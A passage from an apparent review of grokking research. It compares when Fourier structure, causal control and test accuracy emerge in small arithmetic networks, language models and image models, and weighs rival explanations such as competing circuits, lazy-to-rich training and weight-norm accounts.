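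The stalled runs were still improving when they ended, and one had reached a test accuracy of 28%. Howe describes a race in which the loss helps the right groups form but also inflates the weights, which slows later learning. Networks whose groups form early enough generalise soon, while the others stall with large weights.

If this is right, holding the norm down should prevent the stalls. Howe tried four ways of doing so or of limiting the loss, all with same-sum groups at the highest strength:

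| Addition to the same-sum loss | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 1.25 times | 121 |
| Fade the added loss out by epoch 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.7 times | 120 |
| Weaken the added loss when the norm rises | 10 of 10 | 2.8 times | 57 |
| Copy the norm of the ordinary run | 10 of 10 | 6.6 times | 56 |
| Clamp the norm at 45 | 10 of 10 | 8.6 times | 45 |

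No single method reduced stalls by a statistically significant amount, since ten successes out of ten is not reliably better than eight out of ten. When the results for two of the methods were pooled across two strengths, none of the 40 runs stalled, compared with six of the 20 runs without them, and this difference was significant.

The large speed-up comes from the clamp, not the structure. It looked like the strongest support for Howe's account, but the first paper didn't test the clamp alone. Howe's second paper adds that comparison and corrects the first. At a norm of about 45, networks with only the ordinary loss generalised just as fast as those with same-sum groups.

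The grouping does make a network less sensitive to the norm. Each increase of 10 in the clamped norm made ordinary training about 31 times slower, and when the norm was 20 above its best value, no ordinary network generalised within the training budget. With same-sum groups, an increase of 10 made training only 1.22 times slower. But below a norm of about 35 to 40, ordinary networks generalised within hundreds of epochs, while those with groups stalled. These figures come from three seeds per norm.

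The added loss also made generalisation less reliable in other architectures. In two-layer transformers, one of three same-sum runs generalised, compared with all three ordinary runs. In transformers with LayerNorm, two of five same-sum runs generalised, compared with all five ordinary runs. With the clamp, all same-sum runs generalised in both architectures.

### A short early push

Two variants give better evidence that imposed structure can speed up grokking. In one, Howe applied the same-sum loss only during the first 2,000 epochs and trained the networks normally after that. All ten generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. Applying the loss for 2,000 epochs from epoch 2,000 gave a smaller speed-up of 2.1 times, and extending that later window to epoch 10,000 reduced it to 1.9 times. Intervening early in the plateau can therefore speed up generalisation that happens long after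 the intervention ends.

However, Howe reports no run that used random groups during the same short window. Random groups block generalisation when the loss is applied throughout training, but a brief disturbance might leave the network in a better state whatever the groups are. Until someone tests this, the result shows that applying the loss early changes how quickly the network generalises, but only suggests that the structure it imposes is the reason.

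The other variant grouped only mirror images, such as (3, 5) with (5, 3), without using their answers. All 15 runs generalised, also with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. Lower weights can't explain this, because the norm peaked at a median of 103, against about 57 in ordinary training. But only 31% of the training examples had their mirror image in the training set, so this loss was much sparser than the one with random groups. Howe suggests that it was reliable because it constrained the model less. The matching control would pair the same number of examples at random.

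### Two findings about the rise in Fourier structure

Howe also recorded how Fourier structure developed in all 95 runs of the first paper, and reports that no run completed the rise in Fourier structure without generalising. Mehendale and Chopra's results seem to contradict this, because the Fourier IPR rose in all their networks that never grokked.

The two findings are based on very different definitions of a rise. Howe counted the rise as complete when the eight strongest frequencies held more than 80% of the embedding's power. Mehendale and Chopra looked only for the first departure from an early baseline, which could be small, and they measured individual hidden units rather than the whole embedding.

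By the looser standard, Howe's networks show the same pattern as theirs. In the stalled run with 28% test accuracy, the eight strongest frequencies held 54% of the power, about three times the 17% expected from an even spread. Periodic structure can therefore begin to form in a network that hasn't generalised and may not generalise within the training budget.

Howe's finding also doesn't establish whether networks pass 80% before or after they generalise. A network that generalised first would still satisfy it, so the last part of the rise could be a consequence of generalisation. The finding also doesn't extend to every measure of Fourier structure. Swaroop's networks trained on partly wrong labels had nearly the right frequencies and phases but got almost all unseen pairs wrong.

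Howe's check with lower thresholds also doesn't show that Fourier structure emerged before accuracy rose, because a run passed if either Fourier concentration or clustering rose first. Howe cites the first version of Sivasankar's paper, but Sivasankar has since withdrawn that version's main claims.

### Transformers confined to a sphere

An architecture can also restrict which structures a network forms. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, rescaled a one-layer transformer's internal vectors to length 1 before and after each block, so that the network could store information only in their directions. Yildirim also rescaled the output weight vectors to length 1 and multiplied the cosine similarities by 10, which kept every logit between −10 and 10.

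On addition modulo 113, training and test accuracy rose together from the start, without a separate memorisation phase. At the lower of two learning rates, these networks generalised after about 2,400 epochs on average, compared with 54,160 for an ordinary transformer with LayerNorm. At the higher rate, they took 820 epochs without weight decay and 1,560 with it, compared with 7,800 for the ordinary transformer. All ten seeds succeeded in each case. On multiplication, the average fell from 28,220 epochs to about 2,200.

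Bounding the output weights alone didn't remove the delay, so the constraint on the internal vectors matters. It's unclear whether that constraint works by favouring circles, as Yildirim proposes. After training, keeping only five frequencies in the logits preserved more than 99% of the accuracy, so the networks had learned a Fourier solution. But with weight decay, no single frequency explained more than about 29% of the variation in the neurons' activity, compared with up to 54% in the ordinary transformer. Those networks still generalised at least five times sooner, so the speed-up didn't depend on cleaner Fourier structure.

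Yildirim also supplied Fourier structure directly, by setting ten dimensions of the initial embedding to cosines and sines at five frequencies. At the lower learning rate, this reduced the average from 2,400 to 2,120 epochs with weight decay and from 2,480 to 2,100 without it. The gain is small, but the sphere had already removed most of the delay. Using the same initial embedding in an ordinary transformer would better test whether circles are enough. The best evidence on that so far comes from the kernel machines and simple networks of Mallinar and colleagues, which generalised much sooner when their inputs already had the right structure.

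On permutations of five objects, models with the constraint reached perfect training accuracy, but none of the ten runs generalised within 100,000 epochs. Ordinary transformers generalised in eight of ten runs. The constraint therefore doesn't improve training in general, though Yildirim accepts that it may not be fundamentally incompatible with this task.

These experiments show that speed can change greatly and that modular addition can be learned without a long memorisation phase. They don't show that Fourier structure is sufficient, because the sphere doesn't impose it.

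### Removing learned attention

In a separate experiment, Yildirim fixed the attention weights at one third for each of the three positions. With LayerNorm, all ten networks reached 100% test accuracy on addition within 20,000 epochs. Networks with ordinary attention also did so at the higher learning rate, so the evidence that the delay disappeared comes from the training curves. The curves Yildirim shows are from a single seed, and training and test accuracy rise together in them.

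Fixed attention does not strictly force the network to ignore the order of a and b, although Yildirim argues that it does. The same design reached about 99% on permutations, where order matters. A network that ignored order would give the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), which would limit it to about 53% of the whole table. LayerNorm probably lets the network use order, because it rescales each symbol's vector after the network has added information about its position.

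Fixed attention could still make it easier to treat (a, b) and (b, a) alike, which would act like extra training data. A random 30% of ordered pairs includes at least one ordering of 51% of the unordered pairs, and Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappeared as the share of pairs used for training rose to 60%. Howe's mirror-image groups may have helped for the same reason. In both cases, the benefit could come from the researcher building in the fact that a + b = b + a, without any direct role for circles.

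### Pushing representations apart

*The Geometric Origin of Grokking* (2026) describes an added loss, R2G ("Repel-to-Grokking"), that pushes token representations apart. It reports that more runs generalise with this loss on mathematical and language tasks, including some that would otherwise never generalise. It attributes the effect mainly to changes in the representations' directions rather than their lengths.

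The added loss did more than change the speed of training, since it was enough to make runs succeed that would otherwise have failed. This shows that the loss was sufficient in those runs, but not that a particular geometry was. Repulsion alone doesn't specify which numbers should be neighbours. If it acted equally on every pair, it would tend to make the 97 numbers equally distant from one another, which is possible in 128 dimensions but is not a circle. The network would still have to learn the circular order from the training answers.

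### Spreading a solution over more neurons

Structure that appears during grokking can also be dispensable. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They used the sizes of outgoing weights to score how evenly the first layer's neurons contributed to the next layer, where 1 means that all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights. The score was 0.997 when the networks had just memorised their training data, had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 when test accuracy reached 95%, and changed little after that. Judged by timing alone, this concentration in fewer neurons looks like part of the transition.

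Sager and colleagues then changed the learning rule. At each step, before passing the gradient to the optimiser, they rescaled it for every neuron's incoming weights to the same size without changing its direction. The final score rose from 0.60 to 0.99, equivalent to an increase from about 154 equally strong neurons to 254. The networks still learned a Fourier solution, and average test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

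They also switched the rule in networks that had already grokked. The solution spread over more neurons while test accuracy stayed above 95%. Concentration is therefore not necessary for a network to start generalising or to continue doing so.

The result also matters for measuring causal control, because the importance of one neuron can change a great deal while the algorithm stays the same. In the networks with equalised gradients, the effect of deleting single neurons was spread much more evenly across the layer, and accuracy fell less when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

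### Neural collapse and flatness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied flatness and neural collapse, two properties that often accompany good generalisation. Neural collapse is an extreme form of clustering in the last layer before the output, where all examples of a class move to a single point. The class centres become equally and maximally spaced, and the output weights line up with them. The network then assigns each example to the class with the nearest centre. To measure collapse, Han and colleagues divide the spread within each pair of classes by the squared distance between their centres, then sum over all pairs. A low value means strong collapse.

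A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely change the training loss. The amount of change depends on the scale of the weights, so Han and colleagues use relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the output weights. In practice, they calculate it for each example as

‖W‖² × (1 − Σp²) × ‖φ‖²

where W is the output weight matrix, p runs over the probabilities the network gives to the classes, and φ is the representation. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. The middle factor measures uncertainty. With ten classes, it is about 0.02 if the right answer gets a probability of 99% and 0.72 if it gets 50%, with the rest shared equally.

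In two-layer transformers that grokked modular addition, clustering started to increase during memorisation, while relative flatness stayed high until about the time the networks generalised. This clustering measure uses training examples, unlike Golwala's ratio, so memorisation can improve it directly.

Han and colleagues ran a causal test on photographs instead of arithmetic. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and added a loss that rewarded looser clusters. Collapse disappeared, but validation accuracy stayed at around 78% over three seeds, so strong collapse is not necessary for that level of accuracy. They write in the abstract that networks generalise equally well whether training encourages or prevents collapse, but they only tested preventing it.

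Even prevention worked only under narrow conditions. Making the loss ten times stronger made training unstable, and making it ten times weaker had almost no effect. When the training pictures were randomly cropped and flipped, which raised accuracy to 94%, the loss at its original strength no longer prevented collapse. The experiment also removes only the extreme form of clustering, since a network with 78% accuracy must still separate most of the classes.

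To test flatness, the researchers rewarded high values of the measure. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but validation accuracy stayed at about 60% instead of 78%. When they removed the reward at epoch 200, validation accuracy rose to the normal level, a recovery they compare to grokking. Two language models and a vision transformer trained on a larger image set showed smaller gaps of about 4 to 8 percentage points, then recovered similarly.

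Sharp solutions can generalise nearly as well as flat ones in Han and colleagues' own checks, which makes it doubtful that this is strong evidence that flatness is necessary for generalisation, as they interpret it. With a reward ten times weaker, the measure stayed high, indicating a sharp solution, but accuracy was only slightly below normal. With a tighter limit on the weights, the measure was again high and accuracy reached 75%.

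The formula shows that, besides changing the shape of the loss, the intervention rewards uncertain predictions and large weights, either of which could reduce accuracy. When Han and colleagues removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate tenfold, started lowering it on a schedule and introduced weight decay, so some of the recovery could come from those changes. The experiment shows that this reward lowers accuracy while it is applied, and that networks can recover afterwards under different training settings.

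They also proved that collapse can lead to a flat solution, which helps explain why collapse and flatness often occur together. Once a network has fully collapsed, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the output weights. The squared size of those weights grows only quadratically with their scale, but the remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially, so relative flatness eventually falls towards zero, which means the solution is flat. This can happen even when the clusters in the training data don't help predict unseen examples.

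## The same three measurements in language and image models

Unlike a small network trained on modular addition, a language model is trained on most of its text only once, so it never reaches a clear point of 100% training accuracy. There is also no known algorithm to compare it with for most of its abilities. Researchers can still measure accuracy, geometry and the effects of interventions at successive checkpoints, but they need substitutes for the training and test sets and for the output that a theory predicts.

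### Grammar in seen and unseen phrases

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found a substitute for the split between training and test data. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, then tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other has a small error. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

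For each pair, they picked out the shortest phrase containing the error and the word it depends on, such as "those lamp", along with its correct version, "those lamps". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. On five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on unexposed pairs.

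They also split the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, to check whether this lag was due to chance in how the pairs were divided. The real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in 13 of 14 runs. However, they had dropped a sixth phenomenon because it showed no lag, so the fairer count is five phenomena out of six.

The random splits don't control for word frequency. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model might learn the grammar of common words first even if it has never seen the exact phrase. So although the lag resembles grokking, it doesn't show that the models memorised phrases before learning a rule.

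The geometry did not change in step with accuracy. Muckatira and colleagues averaged the difference between final-layer activations for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in exposed pairs, then tested how well this direction separated the two kinds of sentence in unexposed pairs. Separation generally improved during training. But irregular past participles were separable early, and for one form of subject–verb agreement, separation stayed close to chance even though accuracy on unexposed pairs passed 80%.

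The effective rank of these differences was also higher after generalisation than at step 100 in all five phenomena, whereas weights and activations usually compress in modular addition. The two results don't directly conflict, because this rank describes how a grammatical contrast varies between sentences, not how many directions a whole layer uses. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports the more familiar compression in transformers with 405,000 parameters. In all eight hard cases, the rank of their representations fell before they learned the task, then recovered. The eight cases exclude a task the network never learned, which could have helped show whether the fall occurs only when learning succeeds.

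Muckatira and colleagues also found that a few attention heads came to put much more weight on the word that determines the correct form. For the most changed head in each phenomenon, the weight rose by between 0.35 and 0.81, out of a possible 1. But they measured this change from step 100 to the step at which unexposed pairs reached 80%, so it could have happened before or after the exposed pairs improved. They made no interventions, so their results can't show when causal control emerged.

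Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured causal effects on similar grammar tests. They trained a crosscoder, a network that finds a shared set of features in the activations of several checkpoints. They then estimated how much deleting each feature would harm the model's choice of the correct form. In Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens.

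The features behind that accuracy kept changing. Detectors for particular word fragments lost influence, while detectors for grammatical categories gained it. Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints and found that the last one accounted for 99% of the combined effect of a feature that responds to prepositions. A component can therefore become important long after the model has acquired the ability it supports. The checkpoints are too far apart to date these changes closely, and the researchers estimated the effects from gradients rather than measuring them by deleting features.

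### When steering starts to work

*Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines when during training it becomes effective to steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. The main model was Crystal, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue so that it could respond sensibly to prompts.

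At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model pairs of short scenarios, one evoking the target emotion and the other a different emotion. They found the main direction in which the activations differed and added it to the top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the model's responses on a scale where the fully trained model's steered response counted as 10.

Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger when prompted before then. Steering towards fear also worked relatively early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust worked later and had weaker effects.

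She and her colleagues attribute these differences to linear separability, which they measured by how strongly activations for new scenarios aligned with the direction. For anger, the alignment looked like noise before 48% of training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68%. Emotions that became steerable earlier also seemed to form more distinct clusters. This does not explain why anger becomes separable before sadness. The scoring may also contribute to the differences, because the unsteered chatbot often replied to an insult with "I'm sorry to hear that", which makes added anger easier to notice than added sadness.

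Separability and steerability emerge close together in time partly because both measures use the same direction, which the researchers recalculated at every checkpoint. If that direction is mostly noise, it will neither separate the scenarios nor steer the model. The failure before 68% therefore shows that this method had not found a usable direction, but the model may still have had one.

They also steered the model towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how far through training each change came:

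| Question set | Largest jump in alignment between layers | Steering improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 63% | 65% |
| RACE | 93% | 90% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy | 100% | 98% |

Neither change consistently comes first. Most of the checkpoints for which She and colleagues list accuracy are 4 to 8 percentage points apart, so gaps of up to three points would be weak evidence of order anyway. If alignment grows throughout training, its largest jump will naturally fall near the end.

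*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that separability and steering correlate across model families, even after controlling for major confounders. The correlation doesn't show which develops first.

### Directions that can be read but don't steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured all three changes in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers. A linear probe reading the relevant variable from the activations scored at least 0.99 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance. The models' answers took much longer to reflect that variable. In the largest model, the score for these answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

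Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal.

The gap between the probe and the models' answers is clear, although the probe may have been picking up something easily available in the prompt. The earliest checkpoint was step 1,000, so there is no untrained model to compare against. It is much less certain that causal control came later, because the tests never clearly showed it. About two of the 48 tests would pass Xun's threshold by chance. Five did, but four of those moved the output in the wrong direction, and the only positive effect was gone by the next checkpoint.

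The size of the push also makes the checkpoints hard to compare. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of 1 was about 26 times the typical size at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun found similarly flat effects at other strengths, which makes it less likely that the push was too weak. But Xun intervened at only one place in the network, whereas She and colleagues changed ten layers.

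### Hidden abilities in image models

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a case in which interventions worked before ordinary prompts did. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They tested it with prompts for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. The prompts were lists of numbers for colour and size rather than words.

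Ordinary prompts produced small blue circles with nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some of the five runs, but never did in the others. Two interventions succeeded in every run from about step 6,000. One strengthened the "blue" part of the model's internal encoding of the prompt and weakened the "large" part. The other, overprompting, used prompts that specified a more intense blue than any in the training data.

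These interventions had some advantages over ordinary prompts. Park and colleagues reported the best result from five levels of overprompting and tried 16 combinations of strengths for the internal intervention. Stronger interventions could also succeed earlier in training. If the model's small circles become bluer gradually, asking for a more intense blue will satisfy the classifier that judges the images before an ordinary request does. However, even the strongest interventions failed early in training, and both methods began to work at about the same step in every run.

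In a third intervention, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that encodes prompts and inserted it into earlier checkpoints, without amplifying anything. In some runs, this let them produce small blue circles from about the point in training when the other interventions began to work. In those runs, the rest of the network could already draw the new combination, and the remaining delay came from how the model encoded the prompt. In other runs the replacement didn't help, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

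They found a similar gap in a model trained on photographs of faces. During 2 million training steps, the model never reliably produced images of women wearing hats from ordinary prompts, but internal interventions began to elicit them at around step 500,000.

Causal control can therefore come before measured accuracy. Swapping the whole representation of a number can't reveal this, but Park and colleagues' interventions put the network into states that its ordinary prompts did not yet produce. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' partly trained network performed better when they kept only the key frequencies in its logits.

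Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking. They tested a combination missing from the training data, whereas grokking experiments usually test a random sample of the same task. They also argue that the hidden ability appeared suddenly, while the internal solution in grokking builds up gradually. But they judged suddenness mainly by accuracy, which can jump even when the underlying change is smooth.

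This is the reverse of the order She and colleagues found for anger, where prompts worked before steering. The two results are compatible because an intervention can fail simply because the researchers chose the wrong direction, strength or layer. When an intervention works, the rest of the network can already use the state it creates. Causal control therefore emerges no later than the step at which steering first works, but a better intervention might have worked earlier.

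### Steering along a curve

A steering method might miss existing control if it moves activations in a straight line when the model arranges them along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in the trained language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The weekday task is addition modulo 7, expressed in words.

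For each possible answer, the activations in one of the later layers were averaged, and a smooth curve was fitted through the averages. The averages for the weekdays formed a loop. Moving the activations along the curve from one day to another made the model's preferred answer pass through the days in between. Moving them in a straight line often made the answer jump between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words.

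To measure how unnatural the outputs became, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from a second curve, fitted to its ordinary answers. They also ran the experiment in reverse, by choosing a path through the ordinary answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The last two columns show how closely the resulting path, and a straight line, matched the original activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match:

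| Task | Output deviation, curved steering | Output deviation, straight steering | Match, path found in reverse | Match, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Curved steering has an advantage partly because the curve from Tuesday to Thursday is built to pass through the average activation for Wednesday, so it is not surprising that the model answers "Wednesday" on the way. The reverse experiment is better evidence because its target came from the model's outputs, although the match for ages was only moderate. Together, the experiments support the view that the curved arrangement guides the model's answers, as Yudin's rotations did for modular division.

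Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar advantage in a small video model that predicts the movement of a car on a hill. Curved steering moved the car smoothly, while straight steering produced blurred or ambiguous positions. The pictures are more informative than the numerical comparison, because the researchers calculated the model's "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations, which partly guaranteed a close match between activations and outputs.

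All these interventions used trained models, so they don't show whether the curve forms before the model can use it. They suggest that straight-line steering can underestimate control when a concept has a curved representation. Neither the anger study nor Xun's study tested curved paths, so we don't know whether this affects the dates for anger or for Xun's tasks. Repeating the weekday experiment at successive checkpoints would let researchers compare when the loop forms, when moving along it changes the answer, and when the model starts to answer ordinary questions correctly.

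## Rival explanations and the order of events each predicts

Explanations of grokking differ on what a network is doing during the plateau, so they also differ on when geometric structure and causal control should appear. If a general solution grows unnoticed alongside a memorised one, the structure and control should both appear before test accuracy rises. If the network's features stay fixed until late in training, all three changes should happen at about the same time.

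### Two solutions competing for the same weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that a network can fit its training data with two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit here is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. The classification loss rewards larger logits even at 100% training accuracy, while weight decay penalises large weights. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces larger logits from weights of the same overall size. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

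They illustrated this with a toy model in which both circuits are fixed lookup tables and training changes only their strengths, w_G and w_M. Both tables are right on the training inputs. On an unseen input, the generalising table adds w_G to the right answer and the memorising table adds w_M to a wrong one. The model is therefore wrong on every unseen input while w_G is smaller than w_M, and right on every one once w_G is larger. The toy model grokked, but test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and there was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

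This theory predicts that causal control on training inputs comes before accuracy rises, because removing the generalising circuit would hurt the logits on those inputs as soon as w_G is above zero. Any structure that belongs to the circuit should also appear before accuracy rises. Compression should come with the rise in accuracy or after it, as the memorising circuit fades. The early rise in excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues found fits this order, as does the late compression in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. The theory doesn't specify how long before accuracy the control and structure appear, since that depends on how fast the generalising circuit grows.

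A memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm for each extra training pair, but a generalising circuit doesn't. Suppose that, to produce a given lead in the logits, the generalising circuit needs a squared weight norm of 400 and the memorising circuit needs 0.4 per training pair. The two need the same norm at 1,000 pairs, and the memorising circuit needs less below that number. Varma and colleagues tested the premise by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on generalisation. For logits of the same size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the generalising networks didn't. The norm needed for logits of a given size varied a lot between seeds, and some memorising networks needed less than the generalising ones.

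The theory predicts that a network should lose its general solution if training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, a change they call ungrokking. The critical size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. They had predicted this because weight decay of any strength favours the more efficient circuit. The networks saw no new examples in the second stage, so this wasn't the usual kind of forgetting, in which new material displaces old.

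Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, and at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, including one at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, because the theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate completely.

The main objection is that networks can grok without weight decay, as one did in Power and colleagues' million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours the generalising circuit and that weight decay adds to this effect, which would explain why grokking is usually slower with less weight decay. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, however, the onset came slightly earlier with no weight decay than with weight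 decay of 0.1. Their network used a squared-error loss, which doesn't keep falling as the logits grow, so the efficiency argument may not apply to it.

### A winner that grows late

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) also describes a competition, but its winner appears much later. In the task, sparse parity, the input is 40 values of 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three. It had 1,000 hidden neurons and trained on 1,000 examples.

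Pruning at each checkpoint removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. As test accuracy rose, the number of neurons left after pruning fell by orders of magnitude, to six or eight in the finished networks. The incoming weights of those few neurons were no larger than average until slightly before the transition to generalisation, when they grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights decayed.

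Merrill and colleagues also tested causal control by keeping only the final six or eight neurons and comparing their predictions with the full network's on test inputs. Agreement rose during the transition, but this timing partly follows from how agreement is scored. Even if the small group had already been computing the right answers during the plateau, it would have disagreed with the full network about half the time, because the full network was performing at chance.

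The neurons' weights don't have this problem, and they suggest that the general solution was weak until shortly before accuracy rose. But the size of a neuron's weights doesn't show whether they point in a useful direction. Chou and colleagues trained networks on the same task, and their measure of the representation improved before the onset. The two studies of competing circuits therefore agree on the mechanism but not on how long the general solution is present before accuracy rises.

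### A slow encoder and a fast readout

Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to the readout, the network's final layer, adapting quickly to the training data while the encoder improves slowly. Structure in the representation should therefore build up throughout the plateau, and test accuracy should rise last. The competing-circuits explanation predicts the same order, but it attributes the late rise in accuracy to the memorising circuit outweighing the generalising one, rather than to a readout that makes poor use of a good representation.

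Chou and colleagues measured the encoder by grouping its representations by answer and projecting them onto random directions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions that leaves the groups linearly separable at least half the time, so a lower value means a better-organised representation. They tracked it on modular addition, permutations of five objects and sparse parity, in transformers and in networks without attention. Roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension happened before the onset for training inputs, and 5 to 50% for unseen inputs.

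The figures for unseen inputs matter more, because memorisation can also organise the training inputs. These figures include the fall before memorisation was complete, so the plateau accounts for an even smaller share. At the lower end of the range, nearly all the improvement came after accuracy had started to rise.

The evidence about the readout is weaker. Chou and colleagues measured how well the similarities between representations matched the answers. Under simplifying assumptions, this match gives the initial learning speed of a new readout. The match was better for training inputs than for unseen ones, and the gap peaked around the end of memorisation and closed as the networks generalised. They interpret the gap as a bias in the readout. But the calculation uses only the representations and the answers, not the readout's weights, so the gap also shows that the encoder organises training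 inputs better than unseen ones.

A more direct test is to freeze the encoder during the plateau and fit a new readout to the same training pairs. The new readout should do much better on unseen pairs if the old one causes the delay, but not if memorisation has filled the representations of those pairs with noise. Chou and colleagues made this kind of comparison on handwritten digits and found that the original readout overfitted much more than the new one.

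### From fixed features to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, and the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the features for input x. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change these features.

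The scale of the output helps determine which kind of training occurs. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and an output of α(w² − 1). When α is 1, w must grow to 1.73 to produce an output of 2, and the output's sensitivity to w grows by 73%. When α is 100, w only has to reach 1.01 and the sensitivity grows by 1%, so the model fits its target with almost the same feature it started with.

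According to Kumar and colleagues, grokking occurs when the network's initial features suit the task poorly, training starts in the lazy regime, and there is enough data for the network to generalise eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together. The network first fits the training data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. They report supporting evidence from handwritten digits, one-layer transformers and networks that learn to imitate another network. The main causal evidence, described in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), is that changes that make training less lazy, such as smaller initial weights or a smaller output scale, also remove the delay before generalisation.

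Under a strict reading, features stay fixed until the transition begins, so geometric structure, control of the new features and accuracy should all appear near it. Chou and colleagues' results contradict this because the critical dimension falls before the transition. He and colleagues' results also contradict it because neurons had already begun to specialise in single frequencies by the end of memorisation.

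These results don't rule out a looser reading of Kumar and colleagues, who place feature learning after training loss is already low, which could mean during the plateau. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyses a two-phase process of this kind. Training quickly reaches the solution lazy training would find, then drifts slowly among solutions that fit the training data, towards the one rich training would find. If features improve during that drift, the changes happen in the same order as with a slow encoder, so their timing can't distinguish the two explanations.

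Chou and colleagues' comparison runs don't separate the explanations either. To train networks that generalised without a delay, they used more training data in five of the six combinations of task and architecture. They also made the initial output weights smaller in five of the six, by a factor of up to 200. Under the lazy-to-rich account, shrinking the output should reduce the delay.

### Large weights

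Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed that networks generalise only when their weight norm is in a suitable range, which they called the Goldilocks zone. A network with large initial weights memorises quickly but generalises only after weight decay brings the norm down. This explanation predicts that structure and accuracy will both appear late when the norm starts too high, and that both will appear early if it starts or stays in the right range. When Howe clamped the norm, ordinary networks generalised much sooner, which supports the second prediction for accuracy.

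Truong and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for the delay between memorisation and generalisation:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation, V* is the squared norm at which accuracy rises, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The constant κ corrects for AdamW slowing the shrinkage. In the main setting, the squared norm has to fall from about 11,900 to 2,500, κ is 0.25 and ηλ is 0.001, which gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. With constants taken from that setting, the formula predicted the delays in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

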